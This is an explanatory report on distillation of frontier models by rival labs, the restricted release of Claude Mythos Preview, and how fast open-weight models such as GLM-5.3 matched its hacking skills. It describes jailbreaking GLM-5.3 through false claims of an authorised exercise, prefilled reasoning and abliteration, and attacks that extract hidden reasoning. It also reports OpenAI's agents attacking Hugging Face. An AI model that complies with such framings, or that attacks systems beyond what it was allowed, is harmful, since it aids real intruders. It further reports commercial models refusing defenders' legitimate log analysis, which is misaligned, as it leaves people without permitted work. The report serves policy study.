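In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. In June, it accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the figures.

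| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When Anthropic disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Alibaba's exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day over 45 days. By the autumn, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

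Copying on this scale costs little compared with training a leading model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week*, a set of admittedly rough notes, gives the price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At that price, 16 million answers would cost about $800,000 if they averaged 2,000 tokens each.

Anthropic says the copiers mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. A laboratory that copied these skills could acquire some hacking ability without seeking it. Copiers can also move quickly. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

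The American government has since backed the companies. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. They also said the copying was the core of the firms' AI strategy and significantly shortened development times. If so, it was a form of proliferation, because the firms gained the capability sooner than they otherwise would have.

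The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may mean the updates, but then the dates they give for the copying are wrong.

The advisory's most important claim for premise 2 is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 went on sale in June and was then unavailable for several weeks. By July Moonshot was already denying that it had distilled K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot would therefore have had only a few weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That is possible, because this kind of training comes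 late in a model's development and MiniMax's reaction suggests that laboratories are ready for it. But the short time suggests that K3 got most of its ability elsewhere.

Outside evidence is thinner. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that academic and industry researchers found striking similarities between K3's output and the hidden reasoning of American models, but said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a distillation campaign that summer but offered no hard evidence. The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic, for example, cites distillation as a reason for chip export controls it already favoured, and cheap Chinese models compete with its own.

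Laboratories outside China also do this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who builds open models, calls distillation standard practice but describes using closed commercial models for it as a grey area. It cites the revelation that Elon Musk's xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. Whether this is legal matters to the companies but makes little difference to premise 2, since a capability that reaches an American rival has also spread.

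There is good evidence that other developers use the leading models' answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how much they gain from it. SCSP warns that scores on standard tests can't distinguish what Chinese laboratories copied from what they worked out themselves.

### OpenAI's test of how cyber skills transfer

In November 2026 OpenAI published an experiment that bears more directly on dangerous capabilities. The company tested whether it helps to hide a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. OpenAI and other developers show customers only a summary of those steps.

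OpenAI took two copies of the same student model and trained them on a stronger teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees, which is the final answers, summaries and use of software tools. OpenAI then trained both students further by trial and error and tested them on cybersecurity tasks with different limits on computation per answer.

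OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news article, reports that the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student after the first stage. After the second stage, it did better only at the highest amount of computation tested and did worse with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the advantage at high computation but not the worse results with less.

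OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much cyber skill a copier can obtain. The result gives this only some support, because a well-funded attacker would probably pay for the extra computation. The experiment also measures only what the hidden reasoning adds. Both students learned from the teacher's visible work, so comparing them can't show how much hacking ability that work passed on by itself. If a student does about as well without the hidden reasoning, hiding it won't prevent most of the skill from being copied.

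### Countermeasures and the next weakest provider

OpenAI says its newer models protect their reasoning much better. In its own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The company also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

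Anthropic claims a similar improvement. According to IBTimes UK, the company said that early evidence suggested a 90% to 99% drop in the data that copiers collect, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

No outside party has confirmed either company's figures, and a developer can't count copying it fails to detect. OpenAI's test also covers only hidden reasoning. Customers need to see the model's answers and what it does to their files and programs. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that this visible work is the most valuable thing to copy from a model that carries out long tasks, and that developers would struggle to hide it.

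If one company protects its models better, copiers may move to another. IBTimes UK also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic had tightened its defences. The report depends on anonymous sources, and nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm it. The high success rate in OpenAI's test of the original Astra makes the report plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

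Commey's method of adding up the rates of different routes shows why one company might achieve little by making its model harder to copy. Suppose, in an invented example, that a copier could get what it needs from any of three similar models, and that each by itself would take a year on average. The three rates add up to 3 per year, so the expected wait is four months. If one provider makes its model twenty times slower to copy, the total falls to 2.05 per year and the wait rises to only about six months. A copier that shifts all its effort to the two easier models would lose even less time. If all three providers make their models twenty times slower to copy, the wait rises to six years and eight months.

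Developers therefore need each other's help here, much as they would need it to slow down. OpenAI says it shares signs of copying with other providers, and the American agencies ask for more such sharing. The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it, which was the objection to Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5.

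### Learning from an example, and from each other's staff

Rivals can also learn from a model without using it, like the open-source harness builders whom Schneier describes. An earlier case shows how hard it is to measure a model's influence on rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way, and published a paper explaining how it had built the model. OpenAI's example may have encouraged DeepSeek. DeepSeek may also have copied OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, and it plainly did research of its own. We can't tell from the four-month gap how much each of these contributed. Once DeepSeek's paper was out, anyone could read how to build such a model, so OpenAI's secrecy about the general method no longer protected much.

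Employees also carry knowledge between companies. Anthropic's founders had trained GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they kept that knowledge when they left. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen documents, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. It is much harder to stop former employees from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

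SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety may help it gain more knowledge from its rivals than it loses to them. Staff departures would then be a weaker route for capabilities to leave Anthropic, but the knowledge its hires bring would also help a frontier developer go faster.

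These movements are easy to count, but their effect is hard to measure. Companies rarely disclose which method a new employee brought or when they adopted it, and nobody can observe when a rival would have developed it on its own. Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might bring another country's bomb forward by up to a year. There is no comparable estimate for Mythos Preview, even though its announcement is one of critics' main objections.

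### Which routes a developer can shut

The table ranks the routes by how well the evidence shows that they spread a capability.

| Route | Evidence | Can a safety-oriented developer shut it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the product | Strong: detailed cases, though mostly from the developer | Only by not selling the model; screening customers reduces it |
| Distillation | Strong that rivals do it, weak on how much dangerous ability they gain | Only by not selling the model; other defences depend partly on rivals |
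| Unauthorised access | Moderate for one apparently harmless case, weak for the reported Chinese one | Largely, by giving access to fewer people |
| Example and people | Plausible and probably common, but nobody has measured the effect | No, unless it keeps the model secret, and even then staff can leave |

Unauthorised access is the easiest route for a developer to close, and spread by example and through people is the hardest to stop. Misuse and distillation fall in between, because both depend on the developer's free choice to offer the model to many customers. Anthropic's record fits this ranking. It gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and the known leak was to a chat group that reportedly used it to build websites. It sold Fable 5 to the public, and within three months American agencies had accused a rival of training on it.

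The best evidence for premise 2 therefore counts more against selling a dangerous model than against building one. A laboratory that built such a model and let only defenders use it would avoid most misuse and distillation, although it could still inspire rivals and lose staff to them. It would also give up sales, which Anthropic says fund its own research and influence.

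## How quickly others matched capabilities that were held back

Sharing a dangerous model with only a few partners protects people only until someone less careful has a comparable model. Two older cases give an idea of how long that takes, and tests from 2026 allow a closer look at Claude Mythos Preview.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any piece of writing in fluent English. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a description of the method but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It planned to release larger versions in turn and watch how people used each. The full model came out on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

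OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had already reproduced GPT-2. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a model the same size as GPT-2. They worked from OpenAI's description and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI's restriction therefore lasted about six months, and it ended because the model was cheap to rebuild. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may not have prevented much harm.

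Meta's LLaMA is a useful comparison because Meta did not set up its AI laboratory on safety grounds. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models, with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Within another ten days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

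The difference between six months and one week reflects how each company controlled access to its model more than it reflects either company's mandate. OpenAI kept the full model on its own machines, so outsiders had to rebuild it, whereas Meta gave the file to many people it hardly knew. If a developer protects its weights, the restriction can last until someone else rebuilds the model. Rebuilding something like Mythos Preview costs far more than $50,000, but the developer's rivals are now companies that were already spending such sums.

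### Three weeks to GPT-5.5

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

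On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model with a 25% success rate would be about equally likely to succeed two or three times.

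GPT-5.5 had caught up with the early April version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had improved the model by May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that month, reports 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 for the newer Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

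OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, but the model's safeguards and the company's control over accounts made it a poorer substitute for Mythos Preview for attackers than its test scores imply. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sceptics said that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence about what would happen if attackers had such a model without safeguards.

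### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how far they lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. American government testers also matched it with Opus 4.6, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was 4 months on the short tasks and nearly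 7 on the long attack. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI considers the 7-month figure the weaker of the two because it has few simulated networks, and a model may get stuck on one awkward step. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not tune its set-up for them. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

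How much ability a lag of a few months represents depends on how fast models are improving. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one 7 months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded this trend. If progress has sped up, open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

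The July estimate also compared open-weight models only with closed models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in capabilities. Two Chinese models soon provided partial evidence on that question.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights to follow. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it with AISI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, a hundred days after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. But it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, which involved writing exploits for 41 flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

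Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on the same exploit test, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). That difference could easily be luck. Kumari also reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber tests, and that some of the American models in that comparison were open only to vetted users.

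Anyone could therefore download a model that rivalled Mythos Preview on at least one important test less than five months after Anthropic decided to withhold it. That was sooner than Anthropic expected. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for the company in May, predicted that models of this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, or November at the earliest. Alex Stamos's guess in April that matching the model's ability to find bugs would take about six months was closer.

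Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test powerful open-weight models, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the result is awkward for Anthropic, because it suggests that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders less time than the company had forecast. CAISI's separate estimate makes the finding easier to believe.

### Why the tests disagree

Other tests place GLM-5.3 anywhere from well behind the leading models to ahead of some of them. Security vendors, which sell related services and gain publicity from striking results, ran two of these tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an October test by Irregular, an AI security firm, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares the result with an American model's.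 Infosecurity Magazine reports a November test by A Security, an Israeli company that uses AI models to look for flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives the scores from another test, which Anthropic designed.

| Test | Who ran it | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | AISI, partly with CAISI | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 of 10, later 3 of 10; Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
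| ExploitBench | Anthropic, using a test built at Carnegie Mellon University | Turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working exploit | Mythos Preview 14% of attempts; GLM-5.3 12% |
| Internal exploit test | Anthropic | Seize control of what a program does next | Mythos Preview 6% of tasks; GLM-5.3 4%; Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0% |
| Multi-stage attacks | Irregular (vendor) | Plan and complete attacks based on real incidents | GLM-5.3 3 of 13 scenarios; GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10 in a different set |
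| Web applications | A Security (vendor) | Find and exploit flaws planted in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 93% of flaws per run; GLM-5.3 86% |

ExploitBench gives the model a flawed version of the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, along with the patch that fixes it. The model only has to turn the known flaw into an exploit, and automatic checks record how far it gets. Irregular's scenarios are longer attacks with much less help, in which the model has to choose a route into the network, move between machines and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits but completed fewer than a quarter of the long attacks, even though Irregular counted a scenario as complete if the model succeeded once.

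GLM-5.2 also lagged less on single tasks than on the network attack in AISI's tests. Irregular says that GLM-5.3 followed a progression it had first seen in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. That would put the lag on long attacks at up to eight months, twice CAISI's estimate. The open-weight models seem to acquire individual hacking skills some months before they can combine them.

Differences in scoring also explain some of the confusion. In May, Cheng and colleagues counted a flaw in ExploitBench as exploited if Mythos Preview fully exploited it in any of six attempts, and it succeeded on 21 of 41. The 14% from September is the share of all attempts that worked. An attacker who can keep trying will care more about the May figure. CAISI also reports a score that gives credit for partial progress, on which Kimi K3 got 32% and the leading American models got about 76%, according to The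 Decoder. Someone who saw only those percentages might think Kimi K3 was nearly half as good at writing exploits, but it had not completed any.

In the vendor test that put Chinese models on top, A Security gave each model a list of leads to follow in web applications, and some of the leads pointed to planted flaws. Each application had 14 flaws, so the two Chinese models' scores of 93% and 86% mean they found 13 and 12, a difference of one flaw. The test also included models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can come first on this test and still score zero on Anthropic's internal test, because following leads in a web application and taking control of a compiled program are different tasks.

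Memorisation can also inflate a model's score. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw that has been there for years. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation doesn't clearly favour the Chinese models, but it makes all such scores a poor guide to what a model can find in the real world. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, because its flaws are public and models may have read about them in training.

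### What attackers do with downloaded models

The official version of GLM-5.3 refuses an openly malicious request. When Anthropic's researchers told it the attack was an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time. It complied 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. They also altered the weights to suppress its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration, after which it always complied. Other people published altered versions within days of the release. Fasano and colleagues say the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models, but nobody outside Anthropic can try abliteration on Claude, because that requires the weights.

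Some of this work costs an attacker little. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. The run took eight hours and cost $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on it. Both flaws were already known, so the exploit threatened only people who had not installed the updates. The full model is harder to run privately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that it has 320 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware points out that running it at a useful speed takes a lot of hardware. That will stop some petty criminals, but not a government or a gang that can rent the machines.

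In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it also sees many of them. The finding is good evidence that attackers use models whose weights are public. It doesn't establish that the model let them do anything they could not have done with older tools. DeepSeek's models were also worse than GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so the case provides little evidence of how much damage the same hackers would do with a model as capable as those two.

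Further evidence may be slow to arrive. Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 because the intruders were using its own machines. A developer has no logs of how people use a model they have downloaded, so investigators have to infer its use from the traces an attacker leaves. The scarcity of known attacks using GLM-5.3 is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model.

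### Restraint spreads too

Rivals can also copy the decision to hold something back. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged release for their own language models. But it took only one group that disagreed, at Brown University, to release a model anyway.

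OpenAI may also have copied Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. In September 2026 it said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies now make organisations register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. But OpenAI had other reasons to restrict access. It had rules for models with dangerous cyber skills before Mythos Preview existed, and in July its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had also put GPT-5.5 on general sale within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, which suggests that Anthropic's example alone was not enough to make it restrict a model.

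Z.ai borrowed part of the idea when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. During the delay, it worked with vetted security partners and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This was better than no warning, but two weeks is a short time to write a patch and get people to install it.

By November some Chinese developers had gone further. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. This change matters because opponents of restrictions often assume that Chinese companies will publish whatever American ones withhold.

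The Chinese government probably deserves more credit than Anthropic. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and it might also limit the use abroad of models it considers world-leading. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If so, the aim is partly to keep them for China. An export ban would mean fewer foreigners get the capability, but the developers would still have it, and the Chinese state could too.

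It is also unclear how well the reductions work. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing hacking material from the training data a good but imperfect balance of cost and effect. Hacking skill can also grow out of ordinary programming skill, so removing only the hacking material may leave much of that skill in the model. Someone with enough hardware can also train the missing skills back into a model whose weights are public. The copies of GLM-5.3 that people downloaded in August are still in use, regardless of what Chinese companies release next.

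### Copying or independent progress

A short lag between a leading laboratory and a rival does not prove that the rival copied the leader. Suppose the leader reaches a capability in April and the rival reaches it in August. If the rival relied on the leader's outputs or example, and would otherwise have needed until the following April, the leader brought the rival's date forward by eight months. The same four-month lag would appear if the rival would have reached the capability in August anyway, in which case the leader had no effect on the rival's date.

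In some cases we can tell how others got the capability. The people who downloaded LLaMA got Meta's own model. The Brown researchers used OpenAI's published method but did the training themselves. GPT-5.5 is close to a pure case of independent development, at least relative to Mythos Preview. OpenAI could not have trained it in the three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and before that hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence against the critics' first premise. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills would still have been on sale in the spring of 2026, unless OpenAI had earlier learned something important from Anthropic or had hurried because of it.

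GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that every improvement came from post-training (the training a developer does after a model has learned from a mass of text), and that cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai set out to improve those skills and they improved more than it expected.

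A developer can do this training without a teacher model, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and reward the model when it does. But distillation also happens in post-training, so Z.ai's account is equally consistent with copying. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and four months after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's announcement may have influenced what Z.ai chose to train for, even if Z.ai copied nothing.

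The evidence from Kimi K3 is just as ambiguous, although American agencies accuse Moonshot of training it on Anthropic's answers. The Decoder suggests that such training, known as distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at exploits than the American models. A lab can distill only the answers it collects, and the models sold to the public block most requests for exploits. This explanation is plausible, but a model trained without distillation would get the same scores if it had little training on exploits.

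Dated training records would be more useful than more test scores. If Z.ai planned its cyber training before 7 April, Anthropic's announcement cannot have prompted it. Moonshot could also retrain Kimi K3 without the disputed answers and compare the two versions, much as OpenAI did with its student models. This would directly measure how much copying contributed. Companies have little reason to release such evidence voluntarily, but a government could require it from firms under its jurisdiction.

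If rivals catch up mainly by copying models through accounts, they should catch up quickly on skills that public models offer freely, such as ordinary programming, and slowly on those that developers block. The present figures, if anything, suggest the opposite. In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier across all the subjects it tested, while AISI later put the same model only five months behind on short cyber tasks. However, the two bodies used different tests and comparison models. For a proper comparison, one body would have to test the same models on both kinds of skill and repeat the tests with each new release.

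Changes in access offer another way to test how much Chinese laboratories relied on copying. If copying was important, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models as much harder to copy as they claim, Chinese models trained after the change should fall further behind. If the lag stays the same, Chinese laboratories were mostly doing their own work. The effect would be clearer in programming or mathematics than in cyber scores, which would fall even without tighter American defences because Chinese developers are now deliberately removing hacking skills.

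## Whether defenders need the capability first

Defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview had a little under five months before anyone could download a model that rivalled it on at least one important test. This head start counts in Anthropic's favour only if the defenders used it to prevent more harm than the model's spread caused, and premise 3 is that they did not. It counts for less if they could have got much of the same protection without Anthropic building the model, which is premise 4.

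### The case for teaching AI to hack

The strongest general case that defence requires offensive ability comes from university researchers, not an AI company. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) begins with the economics of crime. Sophisticated exploits take experts a lot of work, so attackers have saved them for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. Many small organisations have been fairly safe because a tailored attack on them would cost more than it earned.

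AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, take away that protection even if they aren't good hackers. Suppose that an attempt costs $5, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and a success earns $20,000. An attacker who tries a thousand small firms spends $5,000 and can expect a profit of $15,000.

Zhuo and colleagues then argue that the usual safeguards can't stop this. Attackers can get around trained refusals, and a model can learn to hack without hacking material in its training data. Filters miss attacks split into harmless-looking steps, and limits on access no longer help once a comparable model is free to download. They conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and that defenders should build attacking agents themselves to learn what attacks to expect.

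An agent that tries to break in shows defenders which flaws an attacker could use, so they know which to repair first. If they built an agent that only looks for flaws, they would get a long list without that information. An agent that attempts break-ins is also practical to train, because an exploit either works or fails and a computer can score each attempt.

The paper proposes three safeguards:

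- The developer tests each version of the agent for offensive skill, and the result determines where that version may run.
- The attacking agent works only inside a cyber range, an isolated replica of a real network, which keeps a tamper-evident record of everything the agent does.
- The developer uses the agent's attacks to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and releases those instead.

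The last safeguard, an agent that can only defend, would be the most valuable. But a model that gets better at patching vulnerabilities can also get better at exploiting them, as Mythos Preview did. Such an agent may therefore be hard to make, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report making one.

Zhuo and colleagues say that access controls fail because restricted models leak or other people rebuild them, yet their plan relies on restricting access to a model trained to attack. The plan might still work, because an agent that a few people use in a sealed range is easier to guard than a product with millions of customers. But they answer only the objections that such agents are hard to train, that criminals may be slow to adopt AI, and that AI progress may stall. They don't consider whether the defenders' work would help attackers get the capability sooner, which is the critics' main worry.

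### Access, creation and who does the creating

When people say that defenders need a capability first, they may mean any of these claims:

- Defenders need access to the capability.
- Somebody has to create it before attackers do.
- A safety-oriented institution has to be the one that creates it.

Anthropic's case for building needs all of them, but the evidence is much better for access than for the rest.

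Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents illustrates why defenders need access. According to Commey, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then did the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) identifies the model that refused as Anthropic's Opus, although Commey says that Hugging Face did not name the providers.

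Hugging Face needed a capable model that would handle dangerous material, but it didn't need to build one or to have one before anyone else. The safeguards on the commercial models hindered its work, and it used a model that attackers could also download. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

Most countries are in a similar position to Hugging Face. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, while the cost of training a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Other countries therefore depend on access, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut off that access within days. Woodward and Rogoyski advise these countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep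 open-weight models in reserve.

They also compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others access to GPS in a crisis, and this possibility helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If AI follows the same pattern, restricting access will encourage even friendly governments to build their own, so controlled release could cause proliferation without any leak or theft.

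Most attackers do not create the capabilities they use, which complicates the claim that somebody has to create a capability before attackers do. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case used Claude, and the hackers that CrowdStrike observed used DeepSeek's model. They get a capability when a developer sells it or publishes the weights. The important race is therefore mostly between developers who would give defenders a head start and developers who would release to everyone at once. A government with its own AI laboratories is an exception, because it can build the capability in secret regardless of what others do.

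It is harder to show that the creator has to be a safety-oriented institution. Any developer can give defenders access first, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Governments can also require this, as American officials did when they made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. Without such pressure, the character of the leading developer matters more, and two weeks of early access is much less useful than several months. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable argument for leading while governments do little, but the argument gets weaker as they do more.

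In June 2026, Amodei offered another reason for building such models when he wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and helped make the risks of AI undeniable. He had previously thought that only modest measures, such as transparency laws, were politically possible. A real model is probably more persuasive than a forecast. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could have provided much the same proof a few weeks later, and rivals also learn what is possible from a demonstration that persuades legislators.

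### When both sides have the same model

Premise 3 depends partly on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. In software, defenders start at a disadvantage because they have to write, test and send out a patch, then wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Attackers can also compare a patched program with the old version to see what changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says that turning a patch into an exploit this way used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

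Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model of this race. In it, a laboratory decides who gets its new AI and when. The attacker and the defender each try to complete one step per round, and better AI raises their chance of success. If both sides get the new AI at once, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, so the defender gains nothing and may end up worse off. If the laboratory withholds the AI from everyone, both sides stay at the level of the previous generation. The defender does best when it gets the new AI before the attacker.

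This result counts against premise 3. In the model, withholding the AI from everyone has the same effect on attackers and defenders as never building it, and building it and sharing it with defenders is better. But Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can get the new AI only from this laboratory, so the model leaves out theft and rivals catching up, both of which worry the critics. They also estimated how much AI helps each side by asking a panel of language models, which is a weak substitute for measurement.

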